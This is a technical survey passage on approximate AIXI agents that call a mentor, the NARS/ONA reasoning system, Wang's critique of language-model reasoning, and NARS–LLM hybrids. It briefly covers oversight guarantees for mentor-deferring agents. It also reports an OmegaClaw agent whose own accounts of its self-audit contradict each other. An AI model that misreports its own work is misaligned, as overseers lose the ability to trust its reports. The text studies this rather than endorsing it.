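The exact agent is incomputable, so any real version would have to rely on a learned predictor. Suwandi calculates how accurate that predictor must be to call the mentor at the right moments, in a simplified setting with a fixed number of steps. Let F be the highest expected return under the exact mixture and θ the threshold for calling a mentor. Let b be a limit on how much the predictor's errors can change the probability of any outcome, under any policy the planner considers, and let ζ be the planner's own error. The learned rule and the exact rule agree whenever

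|F − θ| > (L + 1) · b + ζ

In the earlier example of reward lost through forecasting errors, b was about 0.24. If L is 999, the right-hand side of the formula is then at least 240. But returns can't exceed 1, so with a threshold of −1, the return of an agent that should act on its own is at most 2 above the threshold. The formula therefore can't guarantee that the learned agent will act when it should.

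Suwandi also gives a cautious rule that never misses a necessary call, which raises the threshold by (L + 1) · b. With these numbers the new threshold is about 239, so the agent would always defer. It can act on its own only if b is below 0.002. A b that small requires an approximation gap η of about a millionth of a bit, if no policy reaches any situation more than ten times as often as the training data did. Raising L to a billion, to guard against more complex events, reduces the permitted gap to about 10⁻¹⁸ bits.

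Those figures apply at the start of an episode. After a history that occurred in a fraction p of the training episodes, the gap for the rest of the episode can be as large as η/p, and Suwandi gives an example that reaches this limit. The gap may thus be 1,000 times the average in a situation that came up once in 1,000 training episodes, and a mentor matters most in such unusual situations.

An agent can also call its mentor at the right moments and still act unsafely between calls. In the earlier tie between editing the code and editing the clock setting, a tiny forecasting error could turn certain success into certain failure in a particular repository. With a threshold of 0, neither the exact agent nor the learned one would call a mentor there, because both expect a reward of about ½. This is consistent with Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem, which assumes the exact mixture, but an approximate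 version needs a separate guarantee for what the agent does when no mentor is in control.

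## NARS: reasoning when knowledge and time are insufficient

Most guarantees for AIXI and its variants weaken when a learned predictor replaces the exact mixture. Pei Wang designed NARS to reason without enough knowledge or time, under what he calls the Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources (AIKR), so it has no exact version to approximate.

### Why Wang rejects optimality

Wang derives a design requirement from each of the three parts of AIKR. A finite system has to manage how it uses its limited speed and memory. Working in real time means that new tasks can arrive while old ones are unfinished, and that a correct answer may be worthless if it comes too late. Openness means that a user can give the system any task it can read, including one it has no skill for, and any fact, including one that contradicts its beliefs.

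Designers of ordinary software avoid these demands by specifying the output for each input, finding an algorithm that produces it, and running that algorithm on every case. This approach fails if nobody can specify the outputs, nobody knows an algorithm, or the algorithm takes too long. For example, a user who asks a coding agent to make a module easier to maintain hasn't specified what the output should be.

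Adaptation, the core of Wang's definition of intelligence, means using past experience to prepare for the future, whether or not the preparation turns out well. Suppose an agent has seen ten tests that read the system clock, and nine were flaky. Treating the next such test as flaky is adaptive even if that test has a real bug. The opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, such as animal instinct. Wang accepts that a fixed program works better in a static environment and that nothing works in a chaotic one, so intelligence has an advantage only where the world changes, but not too quickly.

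Wang argues that no solution can be optimal when knowledge and time are insufficient, because new evidence may overturn any prediction, and a system short of time has to skip possibilities it knows are relevant. Wang's standard is instead "relative rationality", which means doing the best that the available knowledge and resources allow. AIXI's optimality, by contrast, depends on unlimited computation. Wang objects that examining every possibility and picking the best is not what people mean by intelligence, and that tests of intelligence have time limits.

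Wang also objects that AIXI's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. This is misleading, because the environment responds to everything AIXI has done, so a file that AIXI deletes can stay deleted. Only the rule for those responses is fixed. Wang also doubts that any computable rule fully describes the world. This objection is harder to answer, since the success of computable theories in physics doesn't settle it.

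### Measuring evidence

NARS reasons with Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL). NAL's basic statement is S → P, which means that S is a kind of P. In Narsese, the system's formal language, a full stop marks a statement as a belief, a question mark as a question and an exclamation mark as a goal.

The truth-value of a belief measures the evidence for it. Let w⁺ be the amount of positive evidence, w the total amount, and k a constant, usually 1. The truth-value consists of two numbers:

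- frequency, f = w⁺ / w
- confidence, c = w / (w + k)

Nine flaky tests out of ten that read the clock give "clock tests → flaky tests" a frequency of 0.90 and a confidence of 10/11, or 0.91. One more case could move the frequency to anywhere between 0.82 and 0.91. The width of that range is 1 − c, so confidence measures how well the frequency would withstand new evidence. A statement about which the system knows nothing has a confidence of 0, whereas one that has been false in every case has a frequency of 0 and a positive confidence. (Evidence can also come from properties that the two kinds of test share, as Isaev and Hammer explain in *NARS an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Project*, but the example counts only individual tests.)

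Revision combines two bodies of evidence about the same statement by adding their amounts. If the agent examines two more clock tests and one of them is flaky, the totals are 10 out of 12. The frequency falls to 0.83 and the confidence rises to 0.92.

Adding up evidence is valid only if no case counts twice. Hammer and Lofthouse describe a safeguard against this in *OpenNARS for Applications*. Their system (ONA), a version of NARS for practical use, labels each belief with the inputs it rests on and doesn't combine beliefs whose labels overlap. This would stop an agent from using conclusions drawn from a guess to confirm that guess. It wouldn't help if the agent read the guess back from its own notes, because the guess would then arrive as a new input with a new label.

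Revision also makes well-supported beliefs slow to change. If a test has failed 100 times and someone then fixes it, ten passes reduce the frequency of failure only to 0.91. NARS partly compensates by keeping beliefs about recent events separate from its general beliefs, and by reducing the confidence of an event as it gets older.

Wang says that truth-values are not probabilities and that Bayesian updating can't capture how they change. For simple counts, however, the two approaches are very close. When ONA has to compare beliefs, it summarises each truth-value in one number, called the expectation:

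c · (f − ½) + ½

With k = 1, the expectation equals (w⁺ + ½) / (w + 1), which is the KT code's estimate. The KT code is a Bayesian mixture over all possible frequencies with a particular prior, so setting k to 1 has the same effect as choosing that prior. Hammer (2022), in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, nevertheless presents the expectation as a way to account for the amount of evidence without assuming a prior. NARS does differ from a Bayesian reasoner when it derives beliefs from other beliefs.

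### Deduction, induction and abduction

Two beliefs that share a term can support a third. In the table, each rule derives one of three statements about tests from the other two. Each premise has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.9.

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion | f | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Clock tests are flaky; date tests are clock tests | Date tests are flaky | 0.81 | 0.66 |
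| Induction | Date tests are flaky; date tests are clock tests | Clock tests are flaky | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Abduction | Clock tests are flaky; date tests are flaky | Date tests are clock tests | 0.90 | 0.42 |

In deduction, the frequency is f₁ · f₂ and the confidence is f₁ · f₂ · c₁ · c₂, where the subscripts refer to the two premises. Confidence therefore shrinks with every link in a chain of reasoning, but it can be close to 1 if the premises are nearly certain. In induction, the frequency is f₁, the frequency of the premise about flakiness, and the amount of evidence is f₂ · c₁ · c₂ units. Abduction works the same way with the premises exchanged. Both yield at most one unit of evidence, so with k = 1 the confidence of a single induction or abduction cannot exceed 0.5.

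Revision can then combine weak beliefs into a strong one. Each induction in the example provides 0.729 units of evidence, so thirteen from independent sources would raise the confidence to 0.90.

The deduction rule's frequency of 0.81 counts only the flaky date tests that read the clock. If half of the other date tests are flaky for a different reason, and date tests that read the clock are as flaky as clock-reading tests in general, the true share of flaky date tests is 0.86. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a related system, also uses probabilities for the terms themselves, such as the overall share of flaky tests. NARS omits them because a system under AIKR may not know them. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) argues that the two systems often reach similar results when the term probabilities are very uncertain, but that induction without them is a significant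 challenge. NARS therefore probably loses little by omitting them when the agent knows almost nothing about how common flaky tests are, and more when the agent has good statistics.

### Deciding what to think about

Even a small set of beliefs allows far more inferences than a system has time to make. NARS stores its beliefs and tasks under concepts, one for each term. At each step it picks a task and a related belief, applies the inference rules that fit them, and stores the results. The choice is random but weighted by priority, which depends on an item's quality, past usefulness and relevance to the present situation.

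ONA replaces the random choice of tasks with a queue of fixed size, from which it takes the items with the highest priority. Each step takes roughly constant time. The priority of a new conclusion is the product of four factors:

- the priority of the event that led to it
- the priority of the concept that supplied the other premise, or the expectation of the link between the two events
- the expectation of the conclusion
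- 1 / log₂(1 + n), where n is the number of parts in the statement

The last factor mildly favors simpler statements. A statement with three parts gets a factor of 1/2, and one with seven parts gets 1/3. Under the universal prior, by contrast, four extra bits reduce a hypothesis's weight by a factor of 16. The universal prior also affects AIXI's degree of belief in a hypothesis, whereas ONA's factor affects how soon ONA processes one.

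Priorities fall over time, so the system can turn to new input after a busy period. When memory is full, ONA deletes the least useful concept. Usefulness is the number of uses divided by one plus the number of steps since the last use. A concept used 20 times, most recently 99 steps ago, scores 0.2, while a concept used once, one step ago, scores 0.5, so ONA deletes the concept with 20 uses first. This rule gives new concepts a chance, but it has the same risk as pruning a language-model agent's memories by usefulness.

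The system can answer a question early and revise its answer later, instead of working until it has a final one. If asked whether date tests are flaky, it might soon reply with the deduced belief, which has a confidence of 0.66. If it later finds ten direct observations, it can give a new answer with a confidence of 0.91. In one of Hammer and Lofthouse's demonstrations, ONA answered questions about the positions of drawn shapes correctly 80% of the time within 50 steps. If the user repeats a question after the system's priorities have changed, the system may follow a different line of reasoning and give a different answer.

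### Goals and procedures

NARS represents a procedure as a belief of the form (condition, operation) ⇒ result. It learns these beliefs from sequences of events. If the agent sees a failing test, reads the log and then knows the cause, induction produces the belief "(test fails, read log) ⇒ cause known". The further apart the events are, the less evidence they provide. Whenever the condition and operation occur, ONA adds a little negative evidence, then a larger amount of positive evidence if the result follows.

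A goal also has a frequency and a confidence, which together measure how far achieving it would lead to the system's overall desired state. Given the goal "test passes", ONA looks for procedures with that result. If the condition of one of them currently holds and the expectation is high enough, ONA carries out the operation. Otherwise the conditions become subgoals. Suppose ONA believes "(cause known, edit file) ⇒ test passes" but doesn't know the cause. "Cause known" becomes a subgoal, and ONA reads the log because earlier experience linked reading logs to knowing causes. AIXI would read the log because it calculates that the information will raise its expected reward.

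Each step back from the goal is a deduction, so the desire for a subgoal weakens as the plan gets longer. The table assumes a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9 for the goal, and 0.9 for both values for every procedure.

| Steps back from the goal | f | c | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

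An expectation of 0.5 means that the system has no reason to pursue or avoid the subgoal, so with beliefs of this quality, it can plan only about five steps ahead. In *DriftScript*, Brady (2026) shows a variant of ONA picking up a key to unlock a door, but warns that success on longer chains is not guaranteed.

When ONA has no relevant procedure, it tries random operations, which its developers call motor babbling. It stops once it has a procedure for the situation that it rates as reliable. Like MC-AIXI-CTW, it therefore needs random actions to explore, and it may keep using a procedure that works well enough without discovering a better one.

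The logic of goals is still unfinished. Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, shows a problem with how NARS programmers usually express "avoid pain", which is as the goal "no pain". Suppose pressing a button is usually followed by no pain (f = 0.9), but pressing it while a light is on often causes pain (f = 0.7). The system then treats pressing as a means to "no pain" and presses the button for no reason. It may press even when the light is on, because 0.9 is greater than 0.7. Similarly, a coding agent might conclude that it should run commands to avoid losing data, because most commands don't lose any. Xu's remedy is to represent things to avoid as a separate kind of goal. Xu also notes that existing versions of NARS may lack a good justification for their formulas for passing desire from goals to subgoals, including the calculation in the table above.

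### Tests against reinforcement learning

Hammer compared ONA with Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method from 1989. A Q-learner keeps a table estimating the future reward for every action in every state, and corrects it after each step. Both programs received the same simple observations, such as whether the ball was left of the bat, right of it or level with it. Each ran ten times on each task, for 10,000 steps per run.

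| Task | Measure | ONA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Share of shots that hit | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong | Share of balls hit | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without a stop action | Share of balls hit | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Grid world | Food collected | 91 | 87 |

The only large difference was in Pong, where the bat keeps moving until the player stops it. What happens next therefore depends on earlier actions as well as the current observation and action, which violates an assumption of Q-learning. The Q-learner never learned to use the stop action, and ONA failed to learn it in three runs. Without that action, the difference disappeared. The Q-learner's settings may have contributed, because it discounted rewards so steeply that one five steps away counted for only a hundred-thousandth of its value. In the grid world, Hammer's text gives Q-learning a slight lead at the end, but the figures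 in the table contradict this, so the result is best treated as a tie.

A later test used standard environments without simplifying the tasks. In *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning*, Beikmohammadi and Magnússon (2023) ran ONA and Q-learning ten times for 100,000 steps. Q-learning did better at walking along a cliff, driving a taxi and playing Flappy Bird. ONA did better at crossing a frozen lake, especially when the ice was slippery and the player moved in the intended direction only a third of the time. They acknowledge that different settings might have helped the Q-learner on the frozen lake. ONA also had a handicap, because it was told only when it had completed a task, while the Q-learner also received penalties, such as for falling off the cliff.

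Wang's theory predicts an advantage where the rules change, but all these environments had fixed rules. Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues (2021) tested the prediction more directly in *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format*. Five learners had to balance a pole on a moving cart. After a learner mastered the task, the experimenters swapped the left and right controls, and later swapped them back. Every learner's performance collapsed after the first swap. When the controls returned to normal, only ONA did about as well as it had at the start, which suggests it had kept its earlier knowledge.

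This is the best evidence for NARS's main claim, but it comes from only five runs of ONA, compared with 30 for most of the other learners. The experimenters also divided the cart's position and the pole's angle into ranges for ONA by hand, with finer divisions near the balance point. They chose not to reset the learning and exploration rates of the two Q-learning methods after each swap, which left those methods less able to adapt.

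In one of three conditioning tasks that Johansson (2024) describes in *Machine Psychology*, ONA also learned which of two stimuli to choose and changed its choice when the experimenter reversed the rewards. A follow-up, *Modeling arbitrarily applicable relational responding with the non-axiomatic reasoning system* (2025), argues that NARS could learn abstract relations such as "opposite" and apply them to new symbols, but it gives only a theoretical derivation and leaves experiments to future work.

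ONA is thus a reasonable alternative to basic reinforcement learning on small tasks with a few actions. These tests provide little evidence about how well it would work on tasks with as much information as a software repository.

### Principles in place of theorems

Wang derives design principles from AIKR and supports them with working programs, but proves no bound on how well NARS performs. Part of the reason is that NARS puts together a new process for each problem and may never repeat it, so Wang argues that complexity theory, which analyses repeatable algorithms, doesn't apply. Many theorems about learning also assume that the future will follow the same probability distribution as the past, and AIKR rules out that assumption.

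AIKR still allows useful theorems about NARS. For simple counts, ONA's expectation is the same as the KT code's estimate, so it has a guarantee that holds for every possible sequence. After n cases, its total log loss is at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits more than that of the best fixed probability chosen with hindsight, or about 6 bits more for 1,000 cases. It would be difficult to extend such a guarantee to chains of inference and to the choice of what to think about, which produce most of NARS's behaviour.

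Without such results, it is hard to say how well NARS adapts. Wang's definition makes this harder because it counts an adjustment as adaptive even if it makes performance worse. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020) suggests giving task success a slightly larger role in the definition, as people do when they judge animals and human experts. *A General Theory of Intelligence* partly does this by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals with insufficient knowledge and resources.

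Wang answers that NARS addresses a different problem, how a system can learn to do what it can't yet do. In his view, anyone who already has an efficient program for a task should use it. He admires the exactness of Legg and Hutter's definition, but argues that a theory of intelligence is also a theory about the world, so we can't judge its value by mathematical standards alone.

This is a fair reply to someone who points to a single benchmark where NARS loses. But a system that is good at learning should show it over a long series of unfamiliar tasks, and nobody has yet run such a test on a large scale. Wang accepts that most people will doubt a general principle of intelligence until a system built on it is widely recognised as intelligent. Wang also allows that NARS may not be the only way to implement the definition, so a very different design could satisfy it too.

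## Whether language-model agents reason as NARS requires, and systems that combine the two

Wang allows that a system very unlike NARS could satisfy the same definition of intelligence. A coding agent is a candidate because it already works with too little time, memory and knowledge, though that doesn't mean it handles these shortages well. It meets some of AIKR's demands through its language model and others only through its scaffolding, and its fixed weights are an obstacle to meeting at least one.

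### The coding agent under AIKR

| What AIKR demands | How the coding agent does |
|---|---|
| Attempt any task it can read | The model does this well |
| Manage limited speed and memory | The scaffolding does most of this, largely by fixed rules |
| Take on new tasks while others are unfinished | Only the scaffolding can do this |
| Accept evidence against a belief | The model can do this within its context |
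| Keep the corrected belief | Notes can do this, but fixed weights can't |
| Track how much evidence a belief has | Nothing does this by default |

NARS attempts any task that a user can write in Narsese, but in practice a language model is open to far more tasks because it attempts any that a user can write in English or code.

Real-time work is harder for it. *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI* (2026) describes Ollama, a program that runs language models on a user's own computer, as a stateless engine that relies on the agent program around it for memory and persistence. That program can read a new message between two tool calls, drop a task or enforce a deadline. But if it stops the model halfway through a patch, it usually has nothing to hand over, whereas NARS can give a low-confidence answer early and improve it later. (A coding agent could get some of this benefit by always writing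 a rough patch first.)

Relying on other programs doesn't disqualify a language-model agent, because NARS relies on them too. In *NARS as an AGI*, the inference engine normally leaves basic operations to a host system or an outside tool, much as a language model leaves commands to a shell. But NARS selects what to process and what to forget using priorities that change with experience, while most agent scaffolding compacts the context at a set threshold.

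Fixed weights are a more serious obstacle. Suppose the maintainers of a date library swap the order of two arguments. The agent can read the release notes and use the new order immediately, but when the notes leave its context, it reverts to the old order. *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (2025) slightly overstates the problem when it claims that language models can't integrate new information unless retrieval or tools supply it, since a user's message can supply it too.

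NARS also has fixed parts, including its inference rules, but they contain no beliefs about date libraries. A language model's weights contain most of what the agent knows about those libraries. This difference matters because, as Xu explains, AIKR rules out treating knowledge about the world as permanent axioms. The beliefs in the weights aren't quite axioms, because text in the context can override them, but nothing the agent learns while working can correct them. Methods that update some parameters between sessions would remove part of this obstacle.

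The comparison doesn't entirely favour NARS, because NARS changes well-supported beliefs slowly, while a language model can switch to the new argument order after reading one sentence.

The last row of the table also needs qualifying, because a predictor can reflect the amount of evidence without recording it explicitly. If a test has failed once in two runs, or 50 times in 100, the KT code gives the next failure a probability of 50% in both cases. One more failure raises the first estimate to 62.5% but the second only to 50.5%. An experimenter could similarly measure a language model's implicit confidence by how far one more observation shifts its prediction. But the agent has no number for the amount of evidence that it can store, compare or pass on, and notes such as "the clock setting is probably at fault" don't show whether they are based on one observation or fifty.

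### Rules that act and rules that describe

Even an agent that could rewrite its weights would not satisfy Wang. In a talk, *Fundamental Limitations of Large Language Models in Reasoning*, Wang (2025) distinguishes two meanings of "inference rule". A derivation rule is a built-in procedure that a system applies automatically to any subject. For example, given "P" and "if P then Q", the system produces Q. An implication is a statement that a system learns from experience, believes and applies deliberately, such as "lightning leads to thunder". Wang argues that people can teach a language model the rules of logic, but it will still acquire them as implications.

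Wang's slides link to Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, which shows why this could matter. Statements don't produce a conclusion, however many there are, unless something acts on them. In the dialogue, the tortoise accepts "P" and "if P then Q" but refuses to accept Q. Achilles adds the premise "if P, and if P then Q, then Q". The tortoise accepts that too but still refuses Q, so Achilles has to add another premise, and so on forever.

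The dialogue shows that every reasoner needs a built-in procedure, but the procedure doesn't have to be a rule of logic. A transformer's built-in procedure is the arithmetic that turns a context into a prediction, and training shapes what this arithmetic does. The trained network's weights take part in every calculation, so the network doesn't read them as statements and decide whether to apply them. A rule encoded in the weights would be acquired, like an implication, but procedural and automatic, like a derivation. Wang's two categories therefore group together properties that can occur separately.

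NARS provides another reason for doubt. According to *NARS as an AGI*, NARS can emulate any other logic by representing that logic's rules as implication statements. So rules learned as statements are evidently good enough if an underlying mechanism applies them reliably. Wang can reply that this mechanism is a real logic in NARS, while a language model has only statistical patterns. It is then an empirical question whether those patterns include operations that work on any content.

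### Variable binding

Wang thinks that networks can't learn such operations, partly because the operations require variable binding. The rule "S is M, M is P, so S is P" is useful only if M can stand for clock tests in one step and configuration files in the next. An ordinary program stores the current value of M at a named place in memory, but a neural network has no such places built in.

The slides cite work from 1990 by Paul Smolensky, who showed that a network can at least represent bindings. Let the vectors r₁ and r₂ stand for two variables and f₁ and f₂ for their current values. The network stores the sum of their products, and multiplying this sum by r₁ recovers the first value:

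(f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ) · r₁ = f₁

This works exactly if r₁ and r₂ have length 1 and are at right angles. Giving M a new value changes only the stored sum, not the network's weights. But a construction on paper doesn't show that training would produce anything like it.

Researchers have since found binding mechanisms in trained transformers. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a network on short programs that set variables to numbers or to other variables, such as "a = 7, b = a, c = b". To give the value of one variable, the network had to follow up to four links and ignore irrelevant chains. It began by guessing numbers, then learned a shallow rule that favoured early lines, and finally learned to follow the chain. By altering the network's internal activity and observing how its answers changed, the researchers found that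 it used its internal state as addressable memory, with particular components moving values between positions.

That network trained on nothing else. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on ordinary text in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their tasks used patterns of arbitrary tokens, as in "blick dax blick, wug fep wug, zorp lum …", where the answer is "zorp". They identified three stages:

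1. Early layers replace each token with an abstract variable according to its relation to the others, which turns "blick dax blick" into A, B, A.
2. Middle layers continue the pattern of variables and predict an A.
3. Later layers look up which token A stands for in the current example.

Together these results are strong evidence that neural networks can learn to bind variables. They are weaker evidence that a coding agent does so in its work, because the tasks were short and a model may have a mechanism without using it reliably. They also don't resolve Wang's other doubts, about keeping a set of learned rules coherent and choosing the right logic for a problem.

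### Reasoning that varies with the training data

Wang's older argument is based on ChatGPT's behaviour. The rule that "A is B" and "B is C" imply "A is C" holds whatever A, B and C are. But in the 2023 essay *Will ChatGPT and its successors be Artificial General Intelligence?*, Wang observes that ChatGPT reasoned well in many examples and was obviously confused in others, often depending on how much training data it had for the topic. Wang concludes that it was imitating how people talk. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) went further after trying 21 problems, calling the model "utterly incapable of reasoning".

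Later evidence partly supported the observation. The 2025 slides cite *GSM-Symbolic*, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. Models did worse when only the numbers changed, and much worse when the problem included an irrelevant clause. Those models are now old, and Wang notes that a new version usually fixes some earlier failures.

Varying performance is weak evidence that a system only imitates reasoning, because people's performance also varies with content and the same argument would apply to them. In the Wason selection task, which Wang's slides mention, people choose which cards to turn over to check an if-then rule. Most fail when the rule is about letters and numbers, but do much better when it is about who may drink alcohol.

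NARS's conclusions are also meant to depend on its experience, and only its rules are independent of content. A fair test of a language model therefore has to keep the evidence the same and change the words, or use material the model can't have seen before. Ozelim and Zenil's tasks with hidden programs come close to such a test. The best models solved most of the tasks but often switched from correct to incorrect answers as they were given more examples, which suggests that they have some general ability but use it unreliably. The Debrief reports that in a simpler test by Brown University researchers, GPT-4 and the small model Gemma-7B learned rules of propositional logic from examples as accurately as people did.

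The essay also said the technology was probably useless for solving problems beyond the current human consensus. That forecast was wrong, because language models have since proved mathematical theorems that nobody had proved before.

### Whose goals a language-model agent has

The same essay describes a language model's primary goal as speaking like a person, whereas an intelligent system uses language to serve its own needs and will say something unusual if that suits its purpose. The 2025 slides extend the criticism to agents that take goal-driven actions, with the question "which 'goals'?"

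Pretraining can fairly be said to aim at speaking like a person, but that doesn't describe the training that follows. Wang's essay itself describes a later stage in which trainers reward and punish replies. Training can also reward a coding agent for passing tests, even if its code looks odd.

Coming from outside can't disqualify the agent's goals either, because NARS also gets its first goals from designers and users. The two systems differ more in how goals develop. NARS gives each goal a measure of its support and a priority that changes with experience, so goals from several users can compete over a long period. The coding agent's goal is a sentence in its context. The agent can derive subgoals from it, such as reading the log, but compaction may delete the user's instructions, as Salle and colleagues observed. An agent that should fix one test and stop may not need lasting goals of its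 own.

Wang is right that the agent's own history does little to shape its character. Two copies of the coding agent have the same weights, with the same tendencies, and differ only in what their contexts and stores contain, whereas two copies of NARS would gradually come to reason differently.

### Solving problems without a reasoning mechanism

Better test scores would not change Wang's view. In the abstract of the 2025 talk, Wang grants that language models solve many problems that usually demand human reasoning, but maintains that the mechanism is fundamentally different from what logicians and psychologists call reasoning. The 2023 essay makes a similar point with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that many people took to be intelligent although it only filled in templates.

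This reply makes sense, because a program that looks up the answers to a test can get a perfect score without reasoning. But the reply also implies that evidence about mechanisms should count for more than scores, and the experiments on variable binding provide some. Wang defines reasoning as deriving new knowledge from existing knowledge, step by step. Wu and colleagues' network follows "c = b, b = a, a = 7" link by link, so it seems to fit that definition in its narrow domain.

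Wang could still object that the network's steps have no justification. NAL comes with an argument for why a conclusion deserves its truth-value, while the only support for a learned mechanism is its record of success. Wang lists validity, reliability, justifiability and explainability as weaknesses of reasoning in language models, and simplicity, efficiency and similarity to human behaviour as strengths. An engineer who accepts this list can simply have another program record the evidence or check the steps, without settling what counts as reasoning.

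The 2023 essay suggested that NARS could use a language model as a source of knowledge and a language interface, without fully trusting it or leaving the core reasoning to it.

### NARS-GPT: a language model in front of an evidence store

*NARS-GPT* follows this plan, with GPT-4 as the language model and ONA as the reasoner. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 translates each English sentence into a structured statement.
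2. The system compares new terms with those in memory by the similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. This helps it avoid storing one thing under two names.
3. ONA stores the statement with its frequency and confidence, combines it with earlier evidence and draws conclusions.
4. When the user asks a question, the system selects a limited number of recent and relevant beliefs.
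5. GPT-4 receives these beliefs with their confidence values and writes an answer that can point to the beliefs supporting it.

The memory can grow beyond any context window, though the user can set a limit, and the system then evicts the least useful beliefs.

Translation is the weak point. In *NARS-GPT inferences*, a session log posted to the NARS discussion group in 2024, the user typed that John and Carl both said there was a fire and that John said he used gasoline to extinguish it, then asked who was lying about what. Although nobody had said that Carl extinguished anything, the system replied that Carl was probably lying about extinguishing the fire, because that belief had the lowest confidence, 0.094.

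The log contains several errors. "John says he extinguished the fire" became the statement that John extinguished it, which lost the distinction between claim and fact that the question depended on. Carl's report of "a fire too" became a new term with no link to John's fire. The belief about Carl was presumably a weak inference from what the two men had in common. GPT-4 then treated low confidence as a sign of lying. In NAL, a confidence of 0.094 means that the system has about a tenth of one observation's worth of evidence, and it doesn't indicate whether the statement is false.

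The input confidences also don't measure the evidence for each sentence, which NAL needs in order to combine evidence carefully. Every translated sentence in the log has a confidence of 0.9, equivalent to nine observations, whether it reports a feeling or makes an implausible claim about gasoline.

One session is weak evidence of how often such errors occur. The project includes scripts for comparing it with GPT-4 alone on a task from bAbI, a set of 20 simple kinds of question about short texts, but its documentation contains no scores.

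### OmegaClaw: a language model that decides when to use logic

In OmegaClaw, which Hammer also developed, the language model controls the system. According to *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, the agent has a memory, a shell and web search, and can call two reasoning engines, one for NAL and one for PLN. By default, it runs for up to 50 turns after a message and then wakes every ten minutes for another turn. This scaffolding supplies some of the persistence that Wang finds missing in language models.

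In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Ben Goertzel, who leads the research programme behind OmegaClaw, describes an agent of this kind that audited seven of its beliefs about itself. The agent reported that five were inflated and that it discovered this only after a colleague challenged them. It later wrote that the colleague had caught two. Goertzel uses these figures to support a mathematical argument about honesty, but they come from the agent's own messages and don't agree.

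The episode also shows that a logic engine can't detect an inflated belief by itself. If a language model enters one with high confidence, NAL will apply its rules to it as usual. The agent proposed regular audits that compare beliefs from different contexts. It later reported that it had built most of the parts, but that they were not yet running in its main loop.

### PCRLLM: checking each step

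*PCRLLM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the language model reason and uses NAL to grade its reasoning. Each problem needs two inferences. A generator picks the rules and invents meaningless terms such as "ID_3939", so that world knowledge doesn't help. The generator then writes the premises in varied English and adds two irrelevant premises and a question about a conclusion. The model must write out both inferences in a fixed format, giving the premises, rule, conclusion, frequency, confidence and sources of evidence for each.

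A NAL engine derives every conclusion that follows from the premises the model wrote down, and scores the model's conclusion against the closest one. The grader also checks that the second step uses the result of the first and, if an answer key is available, that the final answer is right. It multiplies these grades together.

The scoring gives surprisingly little weight to what a conclusion is about. The frequency and confidence are worth 25 points each, while the subject, predicate, type of link, rule and sources are worth 5 each. A final conclusion about the wrong subject can still earn 70 of 75 points, or 93%. The same error loses points again under the answer key, but the overall grade is still 87%.

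Li and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5, each on 100 examples that covered a third of the rule patterns. They tested all three on the same 100 problems and compared each copy alone with two ways of combining the copies' answers. The first takes the best-scoring of the three answers. The second pairs any copy's first step with any copy's second step, which gives nine candidates.

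With the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters), choosing among three answers beat the best single copy, and choosing among nine did better still. The difference between the two methods shrank with the 3-billion-parameter model. Larger models did better overall, but in many settings no more than 20% of the answers passed even fairly lenient thresholds. The larger models also made so many formatting errors that the researchers used a much stronger model, DeepSeek R1, to repair their output.

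These low scores are only weak evidence for Wang's claim that language models don't acquire inference rules properly. The models were tiny by current standards, and 100 examples are very few for learning to calculate unfamiliar truth-values. An experiment with a frontier model that could read the formulas or run code would test the claim much better.

The improvement from combining answers doesn't show that NAL is a better standard than any other. Choosing among nine candidates usually beats taking one if the checker is at all able to tell good answers from bad ones. Li and colleagues didn't compare NAL with a majority vote or a different checker. The check also covers only the step from premises to conclusion. If a coding agent invents the premise "date tests are clock tests" and reasons correctly from it, the step passes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't trace premises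 back to the problem text, so people have to accept or reject them.

Tangrui Li has also proposed closer combinations. The programme of the *NARS Workshop* (2025) describes a network with NAL built into its structure. Its outputs would be logically consistent, but people couldn't easily read its internal logic. In another proposal, NARS would learn what sentences mean by observing the commands a language model gives a robot and what the robot does.

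### From English to executable Narsese

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, leave the final decision to NARS. Their pipeline has four stages:

1. A model translates an English problem into first-order logic, the standard formal language of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not".
2. An ordinary program compiles the result into Narsese.
3. ONA reads the statements and reasons for 20 cycles before it receives the question.
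4. A fixed rule turns its answer into a label. A frequency of at least 0.50 means "true", one of at most 0.05 means "false", and anything else, including no answer, means "uncertain".

The accompanying benchmark, NARS-Reasoning-v0.1, contains 1,000 problems, of which 400 need one or two steps, 300 need three to five, and 300 need six to nine. In one problem, the solver gets several facts about whether Jasiah loves drawings and values creativity, and must judge the claim that Jasiah is not innovative. None of the facts connects creativity to innovation, so the correct label is "uncertain". This label is useful because it distinguishes false claims from claims that lack evidence.

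The compiler changes the meaning of some sentences, such as by turning "if A, then B or C" into "if A, then B" and "if A, then C". For the coding agent, "if the test fails, the code or the clock setting is at fault" would become a claim that both are at fault. If the question is too complex, the compiler may ask only about its first part.

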